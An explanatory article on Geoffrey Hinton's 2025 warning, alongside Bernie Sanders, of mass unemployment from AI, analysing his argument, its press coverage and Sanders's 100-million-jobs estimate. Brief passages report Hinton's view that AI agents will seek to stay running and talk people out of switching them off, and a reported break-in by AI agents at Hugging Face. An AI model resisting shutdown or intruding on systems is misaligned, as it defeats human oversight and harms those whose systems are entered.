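# Geoffrey Hinton's warning, with Bernie Sanders, of mass unemployment from AI

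## What Hinton told Sanders, and why it was reported as news in August 2026

Geoffrey Hinton is a British computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, programs that learn from examples and underlie nearly all of today's artificial intelligence (AI). On November 18, 2025, he told Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, that many people think "massive unemployment" from AI is very likely, and that technology companies are betting on AI to replace workers. Hinton worries that a machine as capable as a person could also take whatever new jobs appeared. Many economists disagree, because when earlier machines destroyed old kinds of work, people found new kinds. Fortune magazine reported the remarks in December 2025 and republished the story on August 16, 2026. The next day, a newspaper in Dubai presented them as a new warning.

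### The two men and the evening at Georgetown

Hinton studied neural networks for decades before they began to work well in 2012. That year, as Combs recounts in *Bernie Sanders and 'godfather of AI' warn about unemployment*, Hinton and Alex Krizhevsky, one of his students at the University of Toronto, built a network that could identify what an image showed. Google soon bought Hinton's startup. In 2018 he won the Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computing, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, and journalists often call the three men the "godfathers" of AI. He left Google in May 2023 to speak more freely about the technology's dangers and, as The Hoya, Georgetown's student newspaper, recalls, told the *New York Times* that he regretted his life's work. In October 2025 he signed a petition for a ban on the "reckless development of superintelligence", meaning AI that would surpass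 human reasoning. Prince Harry and the conservative activist Steve Bannon also signed it. Hinton's background makes him an authority on what AI systems can do and may soon be able to do, but not on labor markets, and his forecast about jobs depends on both.

Sanders ran for the Democratic presidential nomination in 2016 and 2020, campaigning against inequality, and he sees AI as another way for the very rich to pull ahead. By the time he met Hinton, he had called for the government to break up OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. He had also released a Senate report in October 2025 estimating that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years.

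Georgetown's Institute of Politics and Public Service hosted the two men in Gaston Hall, in Washington, for an event titled "AI: The Promise and the Peril". Higgins (2025), a sophomore who had a reserved ticket, reports in *What I Learned From Bernie Sanders and Geoffrey Hinton's Conversation on AI* that the line of students ran through the building and out of its doors. For about an hour, Sanders questioned Hinton and added arguments of his own. Students then asked questions, and Sanders answered some that had little to do with AI, such as those on health care. Georgetown University reports that Hinton was due to greet a group of computer science students afterwards but suggested dinner instead, and Sanders joined them.

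The event took place on Tuesday, November 18, 2025. An advisory issued four days earlier, the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders and 'Godfather of AI' to Discuss the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, had announced it for 6 p.m. that day, and both The Hoya and Georgetown University's computer science department give the same date. Combs's report, which already describes the discussion, is time-stamped 5:15 a.m. on November 19. *AI: The Promise and the Peril*, the recap by the host, the Georgetown Institute of Politics and Public Service, gives the date as "Tuesday, November 19th", but November 19 was a Wednesday.

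Hinton and Sanders spent a good part of the hour on jobs, but they also discussed other subjects. Hinton argued that AI agents, systems that act on their own in pursuit of a goal, will come to treat staying in operation as a goal too, and will be persuasive enough to talk people out of switching them off. He expected robot armies to make it easier for powerful countries to invade small ones because, according to NextShark's *'Godfather of AI' warns of AI's dangers*, he thinks dead soldiers are what makes governments hesitate. The Georgetown Voice's *Do you think that is what Mr. Musk and Mr. Bezos had in mind?* (2025) reports that they also discussed people who turn to chatbots for company. Sanders granted that AI could widen access to health care and speed the move to cleaner energy, but doubted that its present owners would use it that way. When a student asked about faked videos, Hinton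 said he did not expect software to go on detecting them reliably. He suggested showing voters labeled fakes before an election, as a kind of inoculation.

At the end, Sanders asked the students whether AI was a positive force in their own lives, and many raised their hands. Nearly all did when he asked who was worried about it.

### What Hinton said, word by word

Hinton said that "massive unemployment caused by AI" seemed "very likely to a large number of people", as quoted in *'Godfather of AI' says Bill Gates and Elon Musk are right*, a Fortune article of December 4 (Fore, 2025). The sentence later reached the headlines. Sanders's own essay, *The extraordinary opportunities and dangers that AI and robotics pose*, quotes it with "a large amount of people" and "because of AI". Both versions are hedged. Taken literally, Hinton was reporting an opinion that many people hold, without saying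 who they were or quite saying that he was one of them.

Hinton still leans toward their view. When Sanders asked whether Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos, Mark Zuckerberg and Larry Ellison were concerned about massive unemployment, Hinton replied, according to Combs, "They should be but I don't think they are." His answer suggests that he doesn't consider the prospect remote. Fore adds that Hinton expects AI to create some new jobs, but far fewer than it eliminates.

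But Hinton also warned about all forecasts, including his own. He compared prediction to driving in fog, saying "we can see clearly for a year or two", but ten years out "we have no idea what's going to happen". So he treats mass unemployment as a serious likelihood, but he gave no probability or date, and he did not say it would arrive within the year or two he thinks we can foresee. Because the conversation took place in November 2025, that period ends between November 2026 and November 2027. Anyone who thinks he spoke in August 2026 will place its end nine months too late.

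Hinton's bluntest remark was reported in several versions, and the punctuation affects its meaning. Combs prints it as one sentence, in which Hinton says that displaced workers "won't have other jobs to go to" should AI become "as smart as people or smarter". Higgins puts a full stop after the first half and attaches the condition to the next sentence, in which Hinton says that such an AI could do any job those people might turn to. The Hoya and Sanders print only the first half, which makes it an unconditional prediction. Combs's version is probably closest to what Hinton meant, wherever he paused, because he expects no other jobs to be left only if AI reaches the human level and can do them all. Without the condition, he appears to be making the prediction about everyone AI displaces, including people who lose their jobs to today's systems.

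Hinton also asked where the companies would find the "roughly trillion dollars" they are investing in data centers and chips. In Fore's version, he said one of the main sources will be selling "AI that will do the work of workers much cheaper", and concluded that "these guys are really betting on AI replacing a lot of workers". The Hoya quotes these phrases as "AI that will do the work and work much cheaper" and "betting on AI replacing people".

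Georgetown's recap includes a recording of the event but no transcript to show which wording is exact. Landymore's article for the technology site Futurism, *Godfather of AI Predicts Total Breakdown of Society*, also has "a lot of workers", and it appeared the week after the event, before Fortune's. That favors Fore's wording only slightly, because Landymore took at least some of his quotations from Business Insider and Fore may have used the same transcription. The difference in meaning is slight, but "a lot of workers", unlike "people", implies that some will remain.

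More importantly, Fore's quotation has an ellipsis after the trillion dollars, where The Hoya has the clause "you can get subscription fees". Hinton thus allowed that AI companies will also earn money from customers who pay for a tool and go on doing their own work. On this occasion, he treated cheap substitutes for workers as one main source of revenue among others. Earlier the same month, as Landymore notes, he had been more categorical, saying he thought the industry could not turn a profit without replacing human labor. The word "betting" also describes what the companies hope to sell, and they could fail.

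### What would count as mass unemployment

Neither Hinton nor Sanders said how much unemployment would count as "massive", which makes the forecast hard to prove wrong. Their remarks suggest they meant that a large share of people who want work would be unable to find it, and that this would last.

Governments usually track the unemployment rate, which is the share of people working or looking for work who have no job. It leaves out people who have stopped looking, so if laid-off workers give up the search, the rate can hold steady or even fall while fewer people have jobs.

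Displacement is the loss of a job, or of the chance to get one, because a machine does the work. It becomes unemployment only if no other job follows. An accountant who loses a job to automation and is teaching school a month later counts as displaced, but also counts as employed for most of that year. Sanders's figure of nearly 100 million jobs is an estimate of displacement. It would mean mass unemployment only if Hinton is also right that displaced workers will have no other jobs to take, a claim many economists reject.

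The difference between a task and a job also matters. A task is one piece of work, such as checking an invoice, and a job is the set of tasks one person does. Software that does a third of a bookkeeper's tasks may leave the bookkeeper more time for the rest, or it may let a firm with three bookkeepers manage with two.

Economists speak of replacement when AI does work instead of a person, and of augmentation when AI helps a person do more of it. The two can overlap. Suppose a call center buys a program that helps each agent handle twice as many calls. If the number of calls does not grow, the center needs half as many agents, although every agent who stays has an augmented job.

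### From November 2025 to August 2026

The first reports left out the "very likely" remark that later became famous. Combs's article in The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, led with Sanders's concerns about unregulated AI. The Hoya opened with the two men's call for caution and regulation, and The Georgetown Voice, on November 21, gave mass unemployment half a sentence. Sanders quoted the remark in his essay later that month to support his argument that AI could devastate the working class.

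The headline of Landymore's article in Futurism was harsher than its text. The article quotes nothing from Hinton that predicts a "total breakdown of society". The nearest remark is in Combs, where Hinton speaks of the "massive social disruption" that would follow very high unemployment. Landymore doubted the premise, and pointed out that companies' attempts to replace workers with AI agents had often failed, even in customer support.

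Fore's article in Fortune came next. Fore put the "very likely" sentence near the top and set Hinton beside three executives, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, Bill Gates and Elon Musk. According to the headline, Hinton thinks Gates and Musk are right about the future of work and "predicts mass unemployment is on its way". That is much firmer than anything he says in the article, and none of Fore's quotations from him mentions either man. Four days later, Fortune's Chinese edition ran a translation, Fore's *人工智能教父预言:大规模失业即将到来* (2025). The second half of its title means "mass unemployment is about to arrive". The translator kept the hedge in the body of the text, as "in many people's view".

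Tech.co's *Godfather of AI*, an undated article on the same conversation, drops the hedge in its summary, which states that Hinton said AI will "very likely" cause mass unemployment. His full sentence, which refers to a large number of people, appears a few lines later. The article then presents the figure of 100 million jobs as data supporting Hinton, which confuses an estimate of displacement with evidence of unemployment.

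Fortune republished its story at 9:19 a.m. Eastern time on August 16, 2026, as *'Godfather of AI' says billionaires like Elon Musk are right* (Fore, 2026). It contains no new words from Hinton. Fortune dropped Gates from the headline and changed the "recent discussion" with Sanders to "a November 2025 discussion", so readers who reach the third paragraph can see when Hinton spoke. A line at the foot of the page gives the original publication date, December 4, 2025.

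The updating was incomplete, however. Fore still writes that Hinton's warnings "come as the economics of AI face new scrutiny", and supports this with a bank's estimates from the previous November. The article also repeats a warning from Senator Mark Warner of Virginia that unemployment among recent graduates could reach 25% "in the next two to three years". It doesn't date the warning, so republication made the forecast period appear to end eight months later. The headline was in the present tense and appeared under an August date, so anyone who saw only the headline had no reason to suspect that the story was old.

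About seven hours later the Dubai newspaper Al Bayan posted an Arabic article based on Fortune's. *«عراب الذكاء الاصطناعي» يحذر* (2026), whose title means "The 'godfather of AI' warns", describes the warnings as new and doesn't mention Sanders, Georgetown or November 2025. It also says Hinton believes mass unemployment has become inevitable. Nine months and several retellings earlier, he had said that it seemed very likely to many people. The article still reports his view that nobody can see beyond the next ten years.

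Al Bayan also says that Hinton's warnings drew wide reaction in the world's media, and names three newspapers. According to Al Bayan, the Guardian saw a test of whether governments would rebuild their safety nets and vocational training, the Washington Post wrote about missing legislation, and Nikkei Asia wrote about developing countries losing their advantage in cheap labor. Al Bayan gives no title, author, date or link for any of these articles, and the three comments remain unconfirmed. Seven hours on a Sunday is very little time for three newspapers on three continents to respond to a republished story. If the articles exist, they may well be older than August and may be about something else. The Guardian did publish one piece connected to the talks, but it was an op-ed by Sanders. Muldowney, in the newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, says that Sanders cited his recent discussions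 with Hinton and warned that a superintelligent AI might take control of the planet, which is a different subject from safety nets and vocational training. The only August coverage that can be documented is Fortune's own republication and one article in Arabic, which is too little to call a worldwide reaction.

Hinton and Sanders were in the news together for a new event a month later. On September 16, 2026, ten months after the remarks about unemployment, Sanders convened a private briefing for senators of both parties. Hinton was to speak there alongside the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*. A photograph of Hinton talking to journalists after the briefing illustrates another Fortune article, Ma (2026), *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, on the danger that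 AI systems might come to want people out of the way.

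## Hinton's case that displaced workers will have no other jobs to go to

According to the Georgetown Institute of Politics and Public Service, Hinton said at Georgetown that workers who lost their jobs to past technologies could typically find other employment. He reasons that they could because there was always some work the machines could not do, and that an AI as intelligent as a person would leave no such work.

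### The argument, premise by premise

Hinton makes the argument in pieces, across several interviews. Put together, and at its strongest, it has five premises:

1. Earlier machines replaced human strength, or one particular skill, and the people they displaced moved to tasks the machines could not do.
2. AI replaces intelligence in general, which people need for nearly all the work they moved to.
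3. Once AI is as capable as people, it can do any job a displaced worker might turn to, including jobs that do not exist yet.
4. AI will do the work for less than a person would.
5. Firms seek profit, so they will use whichever is cheaper.

It follows that people who lose their jobs to AI will have no other jobs to go to. A typist who lost work to the word processor could become a receptionist, because a word processor cannot greet visitors or calm an angry caller. If AI could do everything a receptionist does, that option would disappear. New occupations would not help either, because an employer could give any new work to the AI on the first day, while a person would still have to learn it.

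The first three premises are about technology, the fourth is about cost and the fifth is about firms' motives. Hinton's conclusion follows without the premise about earlier machines. He needs that premise only to answer the objection that employment has a long record of recovering.

Hinton's argument depends on AI being both able to do any job and cheaper than people. If AI could do only nine jobs in ten, displaced workers could compete for the rest, probably at lower wages. Employers would also keep hiring people for any job in which AI cost more. Many economists dispute this part of the argument because they doubt that a machine will replace everyone in a job just because it can do the work.

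Hinton's prediction of mass unemployment depends less on the profit motive than his language suggests. A charity or a city government on a fixed budget also has reason to prefer the cheaper option. The profit motive matters mainly to his further claim that the savings will go to a few people while most become poorer. A country that shared out the savings could avoid mass poverty even if mass unemployment occurred.

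Hinton offered call centers as an early example of AI competing on cost. The institute's recap describes the workers there as under-trained and inexpensive. If AI can undercut people who already earn little, it should undercut better-paid workers more easily, wherever it can do their work. But the example only shows displacement, because an agent who loses a job to today's software can still apply for one that the software can't do.

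As a forecast, Hinton's argument also depends on a claim that AI will become as capable as people, and roughly when. He has given dates for parts of this. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that he expected AI to surpass the world's best mathematicians within a decade, and to match Albert Einstein perhaps within 20 years. Neither date is enough, because the argument requires AI that can do people's other work too, and a system that beats every mathematician might still be unable to run a primary school classroom.

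### How the claim developed

Hinton predicted mass unemployment more flatly in a Financial Times interview in September 2025 than he did on stage with Sanders two months later. Ma (2026), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says the technology will create massive unemployment*, quotes him as saying in the interview that "rich people are going to use AI to replace workers". He predicted that this would cause massive unemployment and "a huge rise in profits", enriching a small minority and leaving the majority worse off. He blamed "the capitalist system" for this, not AI. These remarks explain why employers would want to replace workers, but not why those workers could not find other jobs.

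Hinton addressed that question cautiously on Bloomberg television on October 31. As Ma reported in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech giants can’t profit from their astronomical investments* (2025), he acknowledged that some economists point to earlier technologies that created jobs as well as destroying them, but said it was not clear to him that AI would do the same. He was much surer that the tech companies were betting on "massive job replacement" because "that's where the big money is going to be". He again blamed "how we organize society" rather than the technology, saying that higher productivity in many industries "should be good".

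Less than three weeks later, at Georgetown, he explained why displaced workers would have no other jobs to go to: AI could also do whatever job they tried next. NextShark reports that he spent a significant part of the hour arguing against the idea that technological revolutions always produce a net gain in jobs. He said that general-purpose AI competes with human intelligence, not just physical labor. "This time really is different," he said, according to Business Insider's account, which Crooks and Liars (2025) reprinted.

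He also raised a difficulty for his own forecast of soaring profits. In Combs's report, he said that many technology billionaires have not absorbed that if workers have no pay, "there will be nobody to buy their products". The most likely reason profits would still rise is that each firm keeps all the wages it saves but shares the loss of customers with every other firm. A carmaker that dismisses 10,000 people loses at most 10,000 buyers, few of whom were about to buy one of its cars. If every employer cuts jobs on this reasoning, they may all end up with fewer customers. Hinton's two remarks are compatible if profits rise at first and sales fall later.

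Hinton summed up his argument on CNN on December 28, saying that the Industrial Revolution "made human strength more or less irrelevant" and that AI is "going to make intelligence more or less irrelevant" (Alleyne, 2025, *A Stark Warning*). Alleyne opens with a firmer version, "Human intelligence is becoming irrelevant", and writes that Hinton predicted millions of jobs could disappear by 2026, but none of the Hinton quotations in the article include that number. According to Ma (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton predicts 2026 will see the technology get*, Hinton expected AI to have "the capabilities to replace many, many jobs" in 2026. This is a forecast of AI's capabilities, and employers might be slow to use them.

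In the same interview, Hinton said that the length of the tasks AI can do roughly doubles about every seven months, and that in coding it had gone from a minute's work to projects of about an hour. He was describing the length of the tasks, not the speed of the machine, but Ma misreports this as a claim that AI does in minutes what used to take an hour. Hinton thought that in a few years AI would handle software tasks that take a month of human labor, and that software projects would then need very few people. That timeline fits his doubling rate, since a working month of about 170 hours is between seven and eight doublings from one hour, which would take a little over four years.

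The same doubling supports a more modest version of his argument, which does not require AI to match people at everything. Someone who loses a job and spends three years retraining would finish after five more doublings and have to compete with systems that handle tasks more than 30 times as long as they could at the start. Other jobs would still exist, but displaced workers might keep finishing their training too late to get them. This version assumes that the pace Hinton illustrated with coding also holds in other occupations, such as nursing or bricklaying, which it may not.

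By the autumn of 2026, Hinton had shifted his emphasis to the danger of losing control of AI. Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, quotes him telling the Guardian in October, "Now we're creating alien beings," and reports that he gave humanity a couple of years to adapt. Booth (2026), in *AI ‘godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton*, reported in the Guardian on November 3 that Hinton feared a large-scale incident that year or the next, such as a temporary blackout of financial or power systems. Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, led with a similar danger for Channel 4 News on November 20.

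TechRadar's *‘It might be that we would have been better off’*, published on November 4, still lists "a huge gap between rich and poor" and the risk of "society being torn apart" among Hinton's concerns. He had predicted such a gap in the Financial Times interview 14 months earlier. His latest remark about unemployment comes from a weak source, Sina Finance's *辛顿说失业是AI巨头赚钱的副作用* (2026) ("Hinton says unemployment is a side effect of AI giants making money"), which carries a notice that an AI generated it. It cites a report of November 25 by the technology site InfoQ, in which Hinton says mass unemployment would be an unintended result of AI companies' leaders pursuing profit. If the report is accurate, he thinks the companies are betting on replacing workers but do not intend to leave them with no other work.

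### Work that might remain

Hinton's fullest recent remarks on jobs come from an October 6, 2026 podcast interview with Nayeema Raza, host of *Smart Girl Dumb Questions*. Huxiu's Chinese account, *“AI教父”辛顿最新警告* ("The latest warning from Hinton, the 'godfather of AI'", 2026), mixes his answers with its writer's commentary, so not every opinion in it is his. When Raza asked which work was hardest for AI to take, Hinton repeated his frequent answer that plumbing should be a good choice for about the next ten years. He joked that AI would learn to host podcasts before it became a good plumber.

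As the joke suggests, Hinton's argument leaves out dexterity. Being as smart as a person is not enough to do any job a person can do, because a plumber also has to reach behind a boiler and loosen a rusted nut. The Industrial Revolution may have made strength irrelevant, but dexterity still mattered. Hinton's conclusion that no jobs will be left depends on capable, cheap robots as well as intelligent software, and his ten-year estimate for plumbers suggests he expects the robots later.

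He was less hopeful about jobs that depend on sympathy. He pointed out that in some medical tests, users found an AI doctor's answers more patient and empathetic than a human doctor's. According to Huxiu, he thinks top-level creative work and some jobs that rely on real human contact are also harder to automate for now, although what AI can automate keeps changing.

Hinton's own research gives a small example of AI taking over work that people used to do. He told Raza that he had gone back to an algorithm he studied 30 years ago and discussed a half-formed idea about it with GPT, OpenAI's language model. The model found a problem, proposed an experiment, ran it on a small dataset and then, within minutes, on a larger one. He compared it to working with a very bright graduate student, except that a student used to take a week to come back with results. The AI was an aid to Hinton, who still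 chose the question and judged the answer, but it did work that he would once have given to a student, who would have learned from it.

Health care is the exception Hinton has explained most fully. According to Ma's article on the Financial Times interview, he said on the *Diary of a CEO* podcast in June 2025 that if doctors became five times as efficient, everyone could have five times as much health care for the same price. He said there is "almost no limit to how much health care people can absorb", provided it costs them nothing. Ma describes health care as the one industry that will be safe, which is a stronger claim than Hinton makes in the quoted remarks.

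If AI makes each doctor *e* times as productive and patients then want *d* times as much care, the number of doctors needed changes by a factor of *d/e*. If both numbers are five, no doctor loses a job. If patients want only three times as much care, hospitals need 60% as many doctors as before, and if they want eight times as much, hospitals must hire more. Hinton expects demand for care to keep up with productivity.

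Hinton applies this reasoning only to health care. Cheaper software might also lead people to want far more software, yet on CNN he expected software projects to need very few people. He may think demand for health care is unusual, and it probably is, since few people would want five times as many insurance calls, even if they were free. But many economists would apply his reasoning about doctors much more widely than he does.

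The health care exception is also temporary by his own logic, because it assumes that AI helps doctors rather than replacing them. If AI could do everything a doctor does, patients could have any amount of extra care without more doctors, and the ratio would no longer be evidence about jobs. Fore reported that Hinton also expects AI to create some new jobs, but far fewer than it eliminates. An AI that could do any job could do those new ones too. Both qualifications therefore apply only until AI matches people at everything, and Hinton has not said how long that will take.

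### Whether "very likely" and "no idea" can both stand

A post on the opinion blog Hot Air, *Can AI and Society As We Know It Coexist?* (2025), observed that Hinton "really tried to avoid making predictions" in his conversation with Sanders. One way he avoided them was to compare looking ahead to driving in fog, with the next year or two clear and nothing visible at ten years. The comparison fits because each stretch of fog removes the same proportion of the remaining light. If every year ahead halved what a forecaster could see, a quarter would remain after two years and less than a thousandth after ten.

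Rapid growth makes distant forecasts unreliable in much the same way. Suppose the length of the tasks AI can do doubles every seven months, as Hinton said on CNN. It would then grow 3.3-fold in one year. If the true doubling time is ten months, it would grow 2.3-fold, so the error makes little difference. Over ten years, though, the two rates give growth of about 145,000-fold and 4,100-fold, a 35-fold difference.

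Yet Hinton does make predictions about the distant future, sometimes in the same interview where he rules them out. He introduced his forecast to the Financial Times with the words "What's actually going to happen", but also said in that conversation that "people who tell you what is going to happen are just being silly".

Taken literally, the two positions contradict each other. If Hinton has no idea what the world will be like in ten years, he has no grounds for calling mass unemployment very likely then. He can't easily mean that it will arrive within the year or two he can foresee, because he estimates that AI will need a few years even to take over month-long software tasks. Although he attributed the view to other people at Georgetown, this doesn't resolve the contradiction, because he told the Financial Times the same thing as his own view.

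Hinton could also defend his warning about jobs the way he defended his warning about extinction. In September 2026 Nvidia's Jensen Huang said that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong, including his estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity. Hinton replied, Constantin reports, that he was not predicting anything specific but pointing to a serious risk, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. Similarly, a government need not think mass unemployment probable to prepare for it. But with this defense Hinton would have to give up the phrase "very likely", which does not describe a 10% risk. His figures are also imprecise. Five days after Constantin's article, the headline of *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI* (Alpañés, 2026) quoted him as putting the chance that AI will destroy us at 1%, though he may have had different conditions in mind.

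The best way to reconcile the two statements is to read Hinton's forecast as conditional. Mass unemployment is very likely if AI keeps improving until it can do nearly any job and if firms and governments keep behaving as they do now. On this reading, he has no idea whether those conditions will hold in ten years. This fits his insistence that the problem is how society is organized. It also fits his closing remarks at Georgetown, where he said that nobody can confidently predict the next decade of AI but that society can still shape it. He would have little reason to urge people to change an outcome he thought was settled.

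"Very likely" is much harder to defend without the conditions. AI would have to become able to do nearly any job, do it for less money than people, and face no law or custom that kept people in work. If each step has an 80% chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all three is only 51%. To be 80% sure of mass unemployment, Hinton would have to be about 93% sure of each step, and nothing he says about predicting ten years ahead suggests that much confidence.

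## Sanders's case that the question is who owns AI

Hinton blames "how we organize society" for the harm he expects from AI, while Sanders more specifically blames the people who own AI. Fox News published his op-ed *AI must benefit everyone, not just a handful of billionaires* on October 6, 2025, six weeks before the Georgetown event. In it, Sanders names Elon Musk, Larry Ellison, Mark Zuckerberg and Jeff Bezos, who are investing hundreds of billions of dollars in AI and robots, and asks whether they want to help the 60% of Americans who live paycheck to paycheck. "Maybe," he answers. "But I doubt it." He thinks they are investing because the technology will make them far richer and more powerful.

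### What ownership has to do with jobs

If a robot does a warehouse packer's $40,000 job for $15,000 a year, the $25,000 saved could go to lower prices, higher pay for the remaining staff or more profit for the shareholders. Sanders expects the shareholders to get it, because they choose the executives who decide where it goes. His argument is weaker where firms compete hard, because customers would get some of the saving.

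Sanders's evidence comes from the past half century. *The Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers* (2025), which his staff on the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions released on the same day as the op-ed, calculates that since 1973 productivity has risen by 150% and corporate profits by more than 370%, while the average worker's real pay has fallen by nearly $30 a week. The pay figure is the weekly earnings of production and nonsupervisory workers, so it falls when people work shorter weeks, and it leaves out benefits such as health insurance. A broader measure would narrow the gap, though probably not close it.

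The staff also cite the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who attribute 50% to 70% of the changes in American wages over four decades to falling relative pay among groups that did routine work in industries that automated quickly. Those losses were in the pay of people who had jobs. If AI did the same to office workers, wages could fall and profits rise without mass unemployment, so Sanders would still have a case even if Hinton's forecast proved wrong.

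Sanders's staff also insist that the outcome is open. If each worker produces 25% more per hour, a firm with steady sales can dismiss a fifth of its workers or keep everyone and shorten the week from 40 hours to 32. The owners can choose either option with the same technology. Sanders's staff recommend the 32-hour week with no loss of pay, and they would require large companies to give workers at least 20% of their stock and 45% of the seats on their boards.

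A displaced worker who received dividends in place of wages would still lose the company of colleagues. *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*, Sanders's Guardian op-ed of early December 2025, lists co-workers alongside parents, teachers and friends among the people who shape who we become. He was writing about people who turn to AI for companionship, but the point also applies to work.

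### How his staff arrived at nearly 100 million jobs

The staff produced their best-known number, the estimate of nearly 100 million jobs, in five steps:

1. They took descriptions of 15,638 tasks, covering 774 occupations, from O*NET, a catalog of American jobs that the Department of Labor sponsors.
2. They asked GPT-4.1, one of the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT, whether AI could automate each task within ten years. The possible answers were not at all, with a human in the loop, partly, or fully. "AI" here included robots and other automated machines.
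3. They combined the ratings into one automation score for each occupation, giving core tasks twice the weight of supplemental ones.
4. They converted each score into a percentage of employees displaced.
5. They multiplied that percentage by the number of people in the occupation in 2023 and added up the results.

For accountants and auditors, 64% of about 1.55 million people comes to 992,214 jobs. The total for all occupations is 97 million. The United States had a little over 150 million payroll jobs in 2023, so the staff were describing the loss of more than three in five. The 20 occupations with the largest losses account for about a third of the total. They include these eight:

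| Occupation | Jobs replaced within ten years | Share of the occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Fast food and counter workers | 3.31 million | 89% |
| Customer service representatives | 2.46 million | 83% |
| Hand laborers and freight movers | 2.44 million | 81% |
| Janitors and cleaners | 1.47 million | 61% |
| Registered nurses | 1.31 million | 40% |
| Heavy truck drivers | 1.03 million | 47% |
| Accountants and auditors | 0.99 million | 64% |
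| Software developers | 0.92 million | 54% |

### What the ratings can and cannot show

The ratings are useful for roughly separating occupations that consist largely of routine steps, such as bookkeeping (76%), from those that don't, such as personal care (25%). They also draw attention to shop and warehouse workers, whom people often forget when they discuss AI and office jobs.

They are much weaker as a count of lost jobs, mainly because of the fourth step. The staff do not explain how they turned a score for tasks into a percentage of people. Suppose AI could do 40% of the tasks on a nurse's list. A hospital could dismiss 40% of its nurses only if those tasks filled 40% of their hours, if fewer nurses could cover the remaining work, and if patients did not receive more care as it became cheaper. The staff gave more weight to tasks that were core to the job, but not to tasks that took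 longer. A ward also needs someone on duty overnight, however many tasks AI takes over.

The staff also asked GPT-4.1 to rate only what AI could do, not what the machines would cost or whether the law would allow them and customers would accept them. It had no evidence about 2035, and the text it learned from included other people's forecasts, so its ratings may partly repeat what enthusiasts and salespeople had already predicted. The staff do not report checking the ratings against the judgment of people who do the jobs.

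The staff also did not subtract any jobs that AI might create. They answer that a factory worker cannot retrain as a programmer if "artificial labor" takes the programming job too. Hinton made the same argument at Georgetown six weeks later. But by the staff's own figures, 46% of software developers' jobs would still exist after ten years, so the retrained worker might find one.

Hinton's views are hard to reconcile with the number in other ways. He still recommends plumbing as a job for about the next ten years, but according to the ratings, most janitors and freight movers would lose their jobs in that time. The staff also did not account for the growth he expects in demand for health care.

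The staff defend the exercise in the report, writing that "no one knows exactly what will happen", that the analysis has "all the inherent limitations of ChatGPT", and that it represents "one potential future" in which corporations push ahead aggressively. These caveats are a fair defense of a scenario, but Sanders left them out two months later in the Guardian, where he told readers that the report "found" that AI and robots could replace nearly 100 million jobs, including 40% of registered nurses. He did not mention that ChatGPT had supplied the percentages.

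The staff also read company filings and investor calls, which are better evidence of what employers plan. JPMorgan Chase expected to need about 10% fewer people in its operations division within five years, while its business grew by more than 25%. This is displacement, but far less than the ratings imply for most office work. The report's summary cuts some of the other quotations in ways that change their meaning. It lists UnitedHealth among companies turning to artificial labor because the company told investors that AI "will direct over half of our calls". The full sentence, printed in a later table, continues "to the best resource", so the software was deciding where to send calls and not necessarily answering them. The summary also omits the Amazon chief executive's remark that the company would need "more people doing other types of jobs".

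### From jobs to loss of control

In his November essay, Sanders quoted Hinton on massive unemployment. In the Guardian op-ed, published within weeks of the Georgetown event, he supported his warning about jobs with predictions from Musk, Gates and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. He did not cite Hinton until his last question, whether AI threatens human control of the planet. He wrote that Hinton had told him it was "only a matter of time" before AI became smarter than humans.

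Sanders spoke more about AI as an existential threat in 2026. According to Scherer's *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse*, he told the Senate in February that "some very knowledgeable people" believed superintelligent AI could "pose an existential threat to the human race". On February 20 he spoke at Stanford University, at an event titled "Who Controls the Future of AI: Oligarchs or the People?" The title was about ownership, but the headline of Gambino's Guardian report, *‘Slow this thing down’*, came from his demand to slow AI development. In the spring he hosted a panel called "The Existential Threat of AI". He still criticized oligarchs, however. The New Statesman (2026) observed in April that he had moved from attacking "oligarchs" to attacking "AI oligarchs".

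Hinton joined Sanders again for the closed Senate briefing on September 16, which Axios' *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm* (2026) had revealed a week earlier. A July break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, prompted the briefing. Sanders wanted senators to hear about the "extraordinary dangers that AI poses for humanity". Hinton was to share the hour with Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the break-in. The Next Web pointed out that no AI company was due to speak, whereas at the Senate's 2023 forums senators had asked technology executives which rules they could accept.

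Afterwards, Ma reports, Hinton told journalists that Congress might have only one year left to impose safety measures. The following week he told the Atlantic that the senators had particularly liked a comparison with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which checks that medicines are safe. He wanted independent evaluators to test AI models in a similar way. Tegmark also called for an "FDA for AI", according to Cirrone (2026), in *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*. In the week of the briefing, Hinton told CNN that a "kill switch" to shut AI down in an emergency would not hold up in the long run, according to The News International's *Godfather of AI says kill switch won't save us from AI* (2026).

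A week after the briefing, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence and create a federal agency for advanced AI, as PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported. The ban addresses a different problem from the one in his Fox News op-ed. If workers or the public owned AI companies, they would receive more of the profits, but they might be no better than Musk or Zuckerberg at controlling a machine smarter than themselves. And the ban would let the current owners keep everything they earn from software that replaces call center agents. Sanders is pursuing both aims, since he has also introduced a bill to give the public half of OpenAI. Slowing AI down would serve both by giving displaced workers more time to find other jobs and researchers more time to make the systems safe.

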